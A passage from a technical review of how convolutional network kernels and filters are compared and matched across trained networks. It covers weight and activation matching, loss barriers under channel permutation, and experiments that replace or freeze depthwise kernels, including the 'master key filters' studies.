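Three kernels allow only six pairings, but a layer of 64 allows far too many to check. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It assigns a number to each row and column so that no similarity exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. In the example, the row numbers can be 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, and the column numbers 0.10, 0 and 0. A one-to-one pairing uses every row and column exactly once, so its total similarity can't exceed the sum of these six numbers, 1.95. The pairing above reaches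 1.95, so it is optimal.

Many-to-one matching pairs each kernel in A with its best match in B, even if that match is already paired with another kernel. Both *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> match best with *b*<sub>1</sub>, and the mean is 0.68. The result depends on the direction of matching, and pairing each kernel in B with its best match in A gives 0.67.

Many-to-one matching is suited to testing whether every shape in A occurs somewhere in B. It ignores how often a shape occurs, so ninety copies of V in one network can all match a single V in the other. One-to-one matching accounts for these counts. With either method, searching for the best match raises the similarity expected by chance. The mean similarity can hide a kernel like *a*<sub>3</sub>, which has no good partner under any method, so a study should also report the spread of matched similarities.

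### Why deeper filters depend on the layers before them

In the first layer, every network receives the same colour channels in the same order, so filters can be compared directly. In later layers, the order of the input channels is arbitrary. The next table shows how this affects a filter with two kernels, using V, H and the Sobel kernels Sx and Sy from earlier.

| Network | First layer | Filter in the second layer | Filter's cosine with A's, channels as stored | After matching the first layer | Best match for single kernels |
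|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | V, H | Sx, Sy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | H, V | Sy, Sx | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | V, H | Sy, Sx | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Network B is a shuffled copy of A and computes the same function, but its filter looks unrelated to A's until we match the two networks' first layers. Network C applies Sy to the vertical edges and Sx to the horizontal ones, which is a different operation from A's. Matching single kernels gives both B and C a perfect score because it ignores which channel each kernel reads.

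Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, match channels by their weights while keeping this context. Written in terms of kernels, the similarity of channel *i* in network A to channel *k* in network B is

$$S_{ik}=\sum_j K^A_{i,j}\cdot K^B_{k,\,p(j)}+\sum_m L^A_{m,i}\cdot L^B_{q(m),\,k}$$

*K* stands for the kernels that produce the channel, and *L* for the kernels in the next layer that take it as input. The function *p* gives the current match for each channel in the previous layer, and *q* does the same for the next layer. Two channels therefore match well only if they are produced and used in similar ways.

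Each layer's matching depends on its neighbours' matchings, which are also unknown. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best matching for all layers together is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm goes through the layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes but can stop at a matching that isn't the best.

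A depthwise filter has only one kernel, so the order of the input channels can't scramble it, but its channel still has a context in the rest of the network. In ConvNeXt, a channel keeps its position through a whole stage, so a researcher could match channels by all their depthwise kernels in that stage at once. In the third stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, each channel would have nine kernels with 441 weights in total. The studies below matched networks built mainly from regular convolutions, so they don't directly test the claim about master key filters.

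### Matching by activation

*Convergent Learning* (2015) was the first study to pair up whole layers in this way on ImageNet-scale networks, and it compared responses instead of weights. Li and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet from different random starts. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They recorded how strongly each channel responded to those images and correlated the responses between networks.

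Li and colleagues used both one-to-one and many-to-one matching. For most channels with a high correlation, the two methods gave the same partner. Where the results differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The researchers suggest that networks may divide the same features among different numbers of channels. If one network represents faces with six channels and another with five, one-to-one matching must pair one of the six with an almost unrelated channel.

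Even with many-to-one matching, the correlations in a layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of channels had no partner above a modest threshold. That share was 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, a different measure of dependence, gave similar matches, so the result doesn't come from using correlation.

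Li and colleagues then predicted each channel of one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other. In all five convolutional layers, a moderate penalty that favoured using few channels gave lower prediction error than no penalty. They concluded that networks share a core of features and also learn small groups of channels that span the same space in different ways. This is similar to the earlier example, where one network has V and H and another has their sum and difference. Godfrey and colleagues found that networks fit together better when the connecting layer can mix channels, which is consistent with this conclusion.

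As with any comparison of activations, a high correlation doesn't show that two channels detect the same feature or have similar kernels.

### Nearly identical weights, different behaviour

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, compared weights on a much larger scale. They trained 104 ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 with various settings, then fine-tuned them for ten more epochs on different sets of distorted images to obtain another 225. This gave 329 networks and 53,956 pairs.

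To measure the similarity of each pair of networks, they matched the kernels in each layer one to one by highest Pearson correlation, which is the centred cosine, and averaged the correlations. To measure how compatible the networks' behaviour was, they tested both networks under eight distortions, including blur, noise and reduced contrast, and correlated the two lists of accuracies. They did the same with 20 larger ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet.

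They expected the two numbers to agree, and often they didn't:

| Pair | Similarity of weights | Compatibility of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 networks N14 and N16 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| ResNet20 networks N01 and N10 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 fine-tuned on contrast, and the same network fine-tuned on all distortions | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 fine-tuned on all distortions, and another trained on them from scratch | 0.13 | 1.00 |

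The high similarities seem to come from fine-tuning the same parent network. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner state that ten of the ResNet50 networks are fine-tuned versions of N1. These ten have a similarity of at least 0.99 with N1 and with one another, but only 0.13 with N2, which was trained from scratch.

The paper doesn't list the parents of the ResNet20 networks, but its similarity table for 20 of them has the same structure. Of the 190 pairs, 33 have a similarity of 0.99 or 1.00, and the other 157 are between 0.15 and 0.31. The 33 high-similarity pairs form closed groups, as parents and their fine-tuned children would. For example, N14 and N16 are in the same group, and N01 and N10 are in different ones.

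Two filters with a correlation of 0.99 can still behave differently. After centring and scaling to length 1, they are 14% of their length apart. Fine-tuning changes weights in directions that affect accuracy on the new images rather than at random, so even a small change can matter a lot.

Another possible explanation is batch normalisation. Its gains, offsets and stored statistics affect a network's behaviour, but the similarity measure doesn't include them. An experiment in the same paper suggests that normalisation isn't the whole explanation. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner copied one convolutional layer from a child fine-tuned on all distortions into N1, which raised N1's average accuracy from 53% to 55%. They report copying 66,048 parameters, which equals the layer's 128 × 512 weights plus 512 biases and leaves none for normalisation.

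When they copied all the convolutional layers, N1 performed as well as the child. They don't say whether they also copied the normalisation parameters this time, so we don't know how much those contribute. The single-layer result alone shows that changes that hardly lower the correlation can improve accuracy.

The low similarities have a different explanation, which is that the study probably compared whole filters throughout, although it calls them "kernels". It must have done so in the copied layer, a pointwise convolution, because each kernel there is a single number and has no correlation of its own. In a layer with 256 kernels of size 3×3, even random kernels would typically reach a similarity of about 0.8 if each were paired with its best match regardless of the others' matches. This is far above the 0.15 to 0.31 in the table.

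The order of the input channels matters when comparing whole filters, and the paper doesn't describe realigning them. Without realignment, even a shuffled copy of a network could look unrelated to the original beyond the first layer, as network B did above. Parent and child networks don't have this problem because fine-tuning keeps the channels in the same order.

Random filters of the sizes in ResNet20 would have an average similarity of roughly 0.15 with their best matches (an original estimate). The values for separately trained networks start at about that level, so they can't show whether the networks learned different filters or similar ones that the alignment failed to find.

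The behavioural measure may also make unrelated networks look alike. Strong distortions reduce the accuracy of almost any network, so two lists of accuracies can rise and fall together even if the weights aren't similar. The ResNet50 pair in the last row had also trained on the same distortions. Most of the paradox therefore seems to come from comparing related networks with a measure that fine-tuning barely changes, and unrelated networks with a measure that doesn't align their inputs.

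### Weight matching reduces the distance only a little

Matching also has a practical use, which is to merge two networks by averaging their weights. Averaging the fifth channel of each network makes sense only if the two channels do similar work. The usual test is the loss barrier, the extra error on the straight line between two sets of weights θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>:

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \mathcal L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_A)+\mathcal L(\theta_B)\big)$$

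Here ℒ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, for most pairs of trained networks, some reordering of channels removes the barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues found partial support for the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained after matching networks of ordinary width, but it shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. For small networks without convolutions, the effect appeared gradually during training, so it isn't simply a property of the architecture. A remaining barrier doesn't disprove the conjecture, because a ResNet50 has about 10<sup>55,109</sup> equivalent orderings and the search may have missed a better one.

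Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between two networks' weights before and after matching and found that it hardly changes in convolutional networks. Successful averaging therefore doesn't show that the matched weights are close together. The last column below is our own conversion, which assumes that the two weight vectors have equal length and were at right angles before matching.

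| Network | Images | Reduction in distance | Barrier after matching | Implied cosine after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Network without convolutions | Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Network without convolutions | MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.36 |

A negative barrier means that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals. The cosine of 0.13 between all the weights of the two convolutional networks is low, and part of it comes from the search.

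To explain why averaging works anyway, Ito and colleagues split each layer's weight matrix into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects an input pattern *v*<sub>i</sub> across the channels and produces an output pattern *u*<sub>i</sub>, with strength *s*<sub>i</sub>. Reordering the channels rearranges the entries of *u*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> but leaves the strengths unchanged.

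Ten trained networks that differed only in their seeds had almost identical strengths in their hidden layers. Their patterns were nearly at right angles before matching, and matching aligned the strong ones more than the weak ones. Even for the strong patterns, agreement in VGG11 and ResNet20 was only about 0.2 or less, out of a maximum of 1. However, the inputs to hidden layers lie mostly along the strong patterns, so aligning these has a large effect on the output.

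An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two layers, one from each network, share a pattern of strength 3, and each also has 16 patterns of strength 1 that have nothing in common with the other layer's. The squared length of each layer's weights is 9 + 16 = 25, of which they share 9, so their cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. Yet the two layers give the same output if the input consists only of the strong pattern.

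A strong pattern is spread over many kernels in a layer, so two layers can share strong patterns without having many similar kernels. A low loss barrier after matching is therefore not evidence that kernels recur across the two networks.

Another matching method searches directly for the reordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. With it, Ito and colleagues obtained a barrier of 0.06 for VGG11, even though the distance between the networks stayed at about 800 and the strong patterns remained unaligned.

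Weight matching seems to find some structure common to separately trained networks. When Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C to A separately, the strong patterns of B and C also lined up with each other. Fitting both to A would produce some agreement by itself, so the strength of this evidence depends on how far the agreement exceeds that level.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths usually require either a shared early part of training or a reordering of channels. The same division between related and unrelated networks appears in Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's data. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that a barrier can remain after good matching because the two networks' activation statistics differ, so a high barrier isn't proof of poor matching. Two networks can also have a low barrier between them without having similar weights.

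An error in matching one layer can also spread to the next. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) work from input to output and delay the final choice of partners by starting with soft matches, in which a channel can correspond partly to several others, and gradually sharpening them into one-to-one pairs. They report lower barriers than earlier methods for separately trained neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. The improvement may not carry over to convolutional kernels, since these networks aren't image classifiers.

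Horioka and colleagues also describe a useful check, shuffling a network's channels to see whether the method recovers their original order. Most existing methods can do this. Success shows that the algorithm works when an exact match exists, but separately trained networks are harder to match because the right partners may be only slightly more similar than the wrong ones. A study like Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's could use the same check to test whether its alignment handles input channels correctly.

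### Matching a network with its mirror image

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, by Bökman and Kahl, matches a single network with a copy of itself in which every kernel is flipped left to right. The reasoning starts with a thought experiment in which a second network begins with flipped versions of the first network's random weights and sees flipped versions of the same images in the same order, so training produces the flipped network. When images are equally likely to face either way, this second training run is as likely as the first. Entezari and colleagues' conjecture then implies that some reordering of channels should align the two networks. This requires each filter to be roughly symmetric or to have a mirrored counterpart in the same layer.

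To test this, Bökman and Kahl matched the two versions by activation, averaged their weights and measured the loss of accuracy. They moved whole channels but never rearranged the weights inside a kernel. They also rescaled each channel after averaging, because the average of two imperfectly matched channels varies less than either one. For example, if two channels vary equally and their correlation is 0.3, their average has 65% of the original variance.

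The barriers for ResNet50 on ImageNet, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Networks averaged | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Two separately trained networks, as reported by Jordan and colleagues | 20 |
| A network and its mirror image, newer training recipe | 4.4 |
| A network and its mirror image, older training recipe | 2.9 |
| A network and its mirror image, with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently | 0.4 |
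| A self-supervised network and its mirror image, four methods | 6 to 12 |

The conjecture alone doesn't predict such a large gap between the first row and the others. But a network and its mirror image aren't independent. They have the same number of filters of each kind and the same random effects of training, and every symmetric filter in one has an identical match in the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether separately trained networks learn the same kernels.

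Mirrored twins are common within a single network. On CIFAR-10, VGG11 networks trained with mirrored copies of the images lost 4.0% of their accuracy when averaged with their mirror images, and networks trained without those copies lost 5.0%. The small difference suggests that ordinary photographs are symmetric enough for twins to form even without mirrored copies in the training data.

If layers in two separate networks each contain a filter and its mirrored twin, both filters can be matched across the networks without flipping. Allowing flips then adds few genuine matches but still raises the similarity expected by chance.

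Bökman and Kahl also trained networks designed to have exact mirrored twins, so they knew the correct partners in advance, and the matching method sometimes paired them incorrectly. Some of the remaining barrier may therefore come from matching errors rather than missing twins.

### Low pairwise similarity with near-zero drift

Gavrikov and Keuper found almost no drift *D* between ResNet-9 networks trained from different seeds, but the matching studies found low similarity between separately trained networks. These results are compatible because *D* compares the overall mix of kernels, while weight matching compares how the kernels are combined into filters.

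Random weights show how far the measures can diverge. Take two untrained regular layers with 64 input and 64 output channels, so that each has 4,096 kernels of size 3×3 in 64 filters. If all the weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the typical results (original estimates) are:

| Comparison | Typical result | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Drift *D* between all the kernels | 0.03 | Nearly the same |
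| Each kernel with its best match among 4,096, centred cosine | 0.93 | Nearly the same |
| Each filter with its best match among 64, cosine | 0.10 | Almost unrelated |

The layers are untrained, yet their distributions agree and almost every kernel has a close counterpart. The filters look unrelated because two filters match only if all 64 of their kernels match in the same order. The same reasoning applies to trained networks, although their kernels have a learned distribution. Two trained networks can have similar kernels but combine them into different filters.

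Ito and colleagues similarly found that, within one set of networks, the strengths of the patterns were nearly identical across seeds, while the patterns themselves were nearly at right angles before matching. Like *D*, the list of strengths summarises a layer without recording which channels do what.

If every kernel in one network had an identical partner in the other, the two sets of coefficients would be the same and *D* would be 0. Large drift therefore rules out a perfect one-to-one match, provided that the measures of drift and matching use the same normalisation and ignore the same changes. A *D* of 0 doesn't imply that such a match exists, as the example of opposite diagonals showed.

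The drift and matching figures come from different networks, so it would help to compute both on the same retrained pair. A researcher could match the channels of two ResNet-9 networks layer by layer, then compare the kernels that connect matched inputs to matched outputs. For a baseline, they could repeat the procedure after shuffling the kernels among the channels of each layer. Shuffling leaves *D* unchanged, so any similarity above the baseline would come from how the networks arrange their kernels rather than from the shapes they have in common.

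## Experiments that replace one kernel with a similar one

If two kernels function identically in a network, replacing one with the other should leave the network's accuracy unchanged. Researchers can therefore test a similarity measure by replacing kernels with ones that score as similar and counting how many more images the network misclassifies.

Swapping kernels is an imperfect test of their similarity. If the network hardly uses a channel, replacing its kernel does no harm, whatever the new kernel looks like. Swapping similar kernels can still reduce accuracy a lot, because ConvNeXt-Tiny has 18 depthwise layers and small errors accumulate. If the rest of the network is retrained after the swap, good accuracy shows only that the new kernels are adequate, not that they are similar to the originals.

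### Eight shapes for a whole network

Babaiee and colleagues ran a strict test, without retraining. They replaced every 7×7 depthwise kernel in trained networks with its closest fit of the form *ax* + *b*, where *x* is one of a small set of candidate kernels, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. An autoencoder like the one in their clustering study generated the candidates, at first from 50, 25 or 10 evenly spaced codes.

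They then used ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to search for a better set. Starting with the 50 candidates, they tried leaving out each one, discarded the one whose removal lowered accuracy the least, and repeated this with the rest. Accuracy stayed fairly level until about ten candidates remained. They sampled four new codes around each of the ten best, which brought the set back to 50, and a second search narrowed these to the eight master key filters.

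| Network | Kernels | Original accuracy | 50 evenly spaced | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | Selected 8 | Random 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |
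| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 70.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

With the selected eight, the Huge network loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, making about a quarter more errors. Tiny makes over a third more. These losses are modest for such a drastic change, but they show that the eight shapes are not fully equivalent to the kernels they replace. Accuracy can also hide changes, since a network may correctly classify some images it used to get wrong and misclassify others it used to get right. The share of images on which the two versions disagree would be a stricter measure.

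Each kernel keeps its own *a* and *b*, so these two numbers could account for some of the result. The test with random kernels helps to show how much. Babaiee and colleagues don't say how they drew the random kernels, but if the weights were independent, the best of eight would capture only about 7% of a trained kernel's pattern (this report's estimate). Most of what survived in each kernel would then be its mean. With the random kernels, the ConvNeXt networks fell to chance accuracy, one in a thousand, so the offsets alone can't explain the result.

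Random noise is a weak baseline, however. Comparing the selected eight kernels with eight picked at random from the trained network, or with eight cluster averages, would better show whether the selected eight are special. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a closer comparison than noise because they look like trained kernels, and most of the ConvNeXt networks collapsed with them too. Perhaps the ten codes missed a narrow range that produces a shape needed to replace thousands of kernels.

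Accuracy guided the selection, so the eight are the shapes that ConvNeXt V2 Tiny can least do without, which aren't necessarily the ones closest to its kernels. On Tiny they do better than the 50 evenly spaced candidates, although the 50 almost certainly allow closer fits. The advantage seems partly specific to the ConvNeXt V2 family. The eight do better than 25 evenly spaced candidates in every ConvNeXt V2 network, but worse in both HorNets.

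The search is also far from exhaustive. One complete pass measures accuracy at most 1,274 times, but there are about 537 million ways to choose eight candidates from 50, so quite different sets might work as well. Babaiee and colleagues repeated the search on Pico and report a "similar" set of eight but give no figure for the similarity.

Networks also differ in how much disturbance they tolerate, so a small accuracy loss after a swap can mean that the new kernels are close to the originals, that the network is robust, or both. In the clustering study, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny had a larger share of kernels close to a labelled shape than ConvNeXt V2 Huge or HorNet Tiny. If the loss depended only on closeness, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny should lose the least, but with 50 candidates it loses 7.6 points, while ConvNeXt V2 Huge loses 2.3 and HorNet Tiny 2.9.

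### Idealised kernels and the spread measure

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari asked whether simple formulas could replace the eight filters. They built each idealised kernel from a small version of the Gaussian blur designed for pixel grids. Filter 8 is the blur itself. For Filters 1 to 4, they took the difference between neighbouring values of the blur, and for Filters 5 and 6, the difference between the values on either side of each pixel. For Filter 7, they used a sharpening formula. They then had only to choose the blur's horizontal and vertical widths for each filter.

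One way to choose it is to match the kernel's spatial spread. The absolute weights act like masses on the grid, and the spread is their variance around their centre of mass. For a kernel with weight *h*(*p*) at position *p*,

$$m=\frac{\sum_p p\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|},\qquad C=\frac{\sum_p (p-m)(p-m)^{\top}\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|}$$

Here *m* is the centre of mass, and the diagonal entries of the table *C* are the horizontal and vertical spread. The edge kernel V has its mass in the left and right columns, one pixel from the middle, so *m* is 0 and the horizontal spread is 1. For a kernel whose rows are all (0 −1 1), *m* is half a pixel to the right of the middle and the horizontal spread is 1/4. Without the absolute values, the formula would divide by zero for both kernels.

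The spread calculation multiplies the size of each weight by its squared distance from the centre, so a stray weight of 0.03 three pixels away counts as much as a weight of 0.27 one pixel away. Trained kernels have many such stray weights. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore multiply |*h*(*p*)| by a second function that decreases towards the edge of the grid. This function is the absolute value of the corresponding idealised kernel with a width of one pixel. It lowers the horizontal spread of Filter 5 from 3.85 to 1.73. Part of that reduction comes from the shape of the function itself, so in their best method they also apply the function to the idealised kernel before matching the two kernels.

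Another experiment compared six methods by replacing all the kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with *ax* + *b* fits from each idealised set, again without retraining. The *l*<sub>1</sub> distance is the sum of the absolute differences between weights, and the *l*<sub>2</sub> distance is the Euclidean distance.

| Method | How it sets the widths | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Spread, using formulas for continuous Gaussians | 64.0% |
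| B | Spread, matched on the pixel grid | 65.7% |
| C1 | Smallest *l*<sub>1</sub> distance, two widths per filter | 62.7% |
| C2 | Smallest *l*<sub>1</sub> distance, one width per filter | 61.0% |
| D1 | Smallest *l*<sub>2</sub> distance, two widths per filter | 62.3% |
| D2 | Smallest *l*<sub>2</sub> distance, one width per filter | 63.8% |

Method B performs best, but the original eight kernels reached 76.7% in the same network. Idealising them lowers the result by another 11 points. The smooth formulas describe the eight kernels well enough to name them but omit details that this trained network depends on.

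Of the two *l*<sub>2</sub> methods, D1 makes worse replacements than D2. This seems odd, because D1 can choose two widths where D2 has only one, so its kernels are at least as close to the eight by Euclidean distance. Both do worse than Method B, which doesn't minimise distance. Lindeberg and colleagues note that the learned kernels deviate from the idealised shapes, so different criteria lead to different widths. They also acknowledge that searching over more parameters might improve the distance-based fits, because they had fixed the strength of each filter in advance. For the edge filters, they scaled the weights to give an output of 1 on an image that brightens by 1 per pixel.

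That fixed strength probably explains a good deal. When the idealised kernel goes into the network, *a* and *b* are free again, so only the centred cosine matters. The table below, calculated from the published weights and widths, compares the two fits for the three most common edge filters. The first pair of columns gives the distance at the fixed strength, as a share of the filter's length. The second pair gives the share of the filter's pattern left unexplained once *a* and *b* are free.

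| Filter | Distance, D1 | Distance, B | Unexplained, D1 | Unexplained, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 50% | 12% | 9% |
| 3 | 41% | 53% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 46% | 62% | 21% | 18% |

Method D1 does clearly better at fixed strength. With *a* and *b* free, it does worse for two of the filters and equally well for the third. So the kernel closest by *l*<sub>2</sub> was not the closest by the measure used in the replacement step. For Filter 8, which covers 63% of the kernels, the two methods choose almost identical widths, so the gap of 3.4 points must come mostly from the other filters. The result doesn't show that spread reflects a kernel's function better than a comparison of its weights does. Minimising the distance with *a* and *b* free would settle whether it does.

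### Training new networks around frozen kernels

The losses almost vanish when the rest of the network can adapt. Babaiee and colleagues initialised new networks with the eight shapes, froze the shapes and trained everything else for 300 epochs. The middle column of the table is for networks pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training after pretraining | Eight frozen shapes |
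|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | – | 81.8% |

Babaiee and colleagues say they trained the networks with frozen shapes from scratch. If so, the eight shapes did better than thousands of freely learned kernels in all four ConvNeXt V2 networks. Each result comes from a single run because repeated training on ImageNet required too much compute.

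Lindeberg and colleagues later ran each setup three times on Tiny. Ordinary training reached 82.79%, the eight frozen shapes 82.70%, and the idealised shapes from Method B about 82.5%. The first gap is about as large as the variation between runs of the ordinary network, and the second is small but probably real. All these networks started from pretrained weights. For the frozen ones, they also sorted the kernels of a fully trained network by type and gave each channel of the new network the matching shape, so the new network didn't have to learn where to use each shape. Testing a version with randomly assigned shapes would show how much this helped.

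The learnable *b* could be an ordinary bias on the output, in which case these networks did not keep a separate offset for each kernel. Every depthwise kernel would then sum to zero, and local brightness could get past the layer only through the skip connection.

In Lindeberg's comparison, the idealised Filters 7 and 8 preserve the brightness of a uniform image, while the published ones turn it into zero, and the idealised set did slightly worse. A network trained with its kernels already in place may therefore not need the depthwise layers to pass brightness on. But this inference fails if the kernels in those runs had trainable offsets, which the paper doesn't specify.

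In another run, Lindeberg and colleagues let the widths of the idealised kernels change during training. The widths changed most for Filter 8, ending with a mean of about 0.8 pixels and a standard deviation of about 0.5. Accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. Different widths evidently suit different channels, but restricting the network to one width barely reduces its accuracy.

### Moving kernels between datasets and architectures

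The master key filters paper had already used frozen kernels from other networks to argue that depthwise kernels are general. Babaiee and colleagues split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes and trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made half. They copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on the natural half. Accuracy was 86.9% both with and without the copied kernels, and it didn't fall as they copied more layers. In their 2014 version of the experiment, Yosinski and colleagues had seen a clear decline with depth.

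When Babaiee and colleagues shuffled the copied kernels across layers, accuracy dropped to 86.2%. Accuracy stayed at 86.9% when they took only the kernels of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network. So it hardly matters which layer a kernel comes from, as long as the other weights can adapt to it during training.

The two experiments froze very different amounts of the network, so the contrast with the 2014 experiment is less direct than it looks. Yosinski and colleagues copied whole layers, including the weights that mix channels. ConvNeXt-Tiny has about 325,000 depthwise weights and 26 million pointwise weights in its blocks, so freezing all the depthwise kernels leaves nearly 99% of these weights trainable. A ResNet50 with all 49 convolutional layers copied and frozen kept 92.5% of its accuracy, and smaller ResNets kept considerably less.

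Babaiee and colleagues then transferred kernels between datasets, using the small ConvNeXt Femto. Starting with trained kernels gives a network an advantage, so for comparison they also restored each network's own kernels, froze them, and trained the network again. The table shows accuracy on food photographs and on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

| Source of the frozen kernels | Training images in the source | Accuracy on food | Accuracy on pets |
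|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 87.6% | 36.3% |
| Same dataset | – | 87.3% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 87.6% | 56.0% |
| Food photographs | 75,000 | – | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 81.8% | 60.0% |
| Pets | 4,000 | 78.2% | – |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 79.1% | 45.2% |

Kernels from food photographs help a network to classify pets, which is good evidence that they aren't specific to food. Larger source datasets mostly give better kernels, even when their images are very different from the target's. But when the network classifies food, the choice of source changes the accuracy by more than nine points, which shouldn't happen if depthwise kernels converged to the same shapes regardless of the dataset, as the hypothesis states. The results fit the narrower claim that the clustering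 studies support, that kernels converge when the datasets are large and varied.

The source network's architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. Femto reached about 67% on pets with kernels from larger ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet, up from 56.0% with its own ImageNet kernels. Kernels from three sizes of HorNet gave between 59% and 63%, and kernels from a HorNet trained only on food photographs still gave 55.5%. When the source was larger or shaped differently, Babaiee and colleagues stacked its kernels in order and filled Femto from the start of the stack, which put many kernels at a different depth than in the source.

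The eight master key filters do even better on small datasets. In the later paper, Babaiee and colleagues report 66.4% on pets and 77.7% on flowers for Femto, compared with 56.0% and 73.2% for kernels copied from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight reached 96.3%, slightly below the 96.9% from ordinary training. Babaiee and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the eight capture fundamental patterns, and they may be right. The gains are also evidence against convergence on small datasets, because a network that would have learned these shapes anyway from 3,680 pictures of pets wouldn't gain 30 points from being given them.

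### What pointwise mixing can do with random kernels

All the experiments with frozen kernels still train the pointwise layers, which contain most of the weights. When Babaiee and colleagues instead froze the pointwise layers and trained the depthwise kernels, accuracy fell on five of six datasets, even with pointwise weights learned on the same images. On the food dataset it dropped from 87.6% to 63.6%. They suspect that the frozen layers make the remaining weights hard to optimise. Since training the depthwise kernels did not make up for fixed pointwise weights, these results raise the question of how much the pointwise layers compensate when the kernels are frozen.

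In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) left all spatial kernels at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, networks with a pointwise layer after each spatial one, including ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal training, while networks without such layers lost at least 16. On ImageNet, the losses were 3.2 to 8.2 points with pointwise layers and 35.3 points for ResNet-18, which has none after its spatial convolutions.

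The reason is simple algebra. Let a regular convolution apply kernels *K*<sub>j,m</sub> to input channels *X*<sub>m</sub>, and let a pointwise layer combine its outputs with weights *W*<sub>i,j</sub>. If nothing comes between the two layers, the sums can change places:

$$\sum_j W_{i,j}\Big(\sum_m K_{j,m}*X_m\Big)=\sum_m\Big(\sum_j W_{i,j}\,K_{j,m}\Big)*X_m$$

The bracketed term on the right is a new kernel, a linear combination of the random ones. A 3×3 filter with *c* input channels has 9*c* weights, so 9*c* random filters are enough to build any filter exactly (this step is added here). That is nine times the usual number of filters in a layer with as many output channels as input channels.

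The result of Gavrikov and Keuper's own experiment agrees well with this count. They inserted a pointwise layer directly after every spatial convolution of a ResNet-18 and multiplied the number of random filters feeding into that layer. The unmodified network reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training.

| Random filters, relative to the original layer | ImageNet accuracy, random kernels frozen |
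|---|---|
| No added pointwise layer | 37.9% |
| Same number | 61.3% |
| 8 times | 71.3% |
| 64 times | 72.5% |
| 128 times | 72.3% |

In the networks with 64 times as many filters, letting the kernels learn gave 71.9%, so learning them brought no benefit at all.

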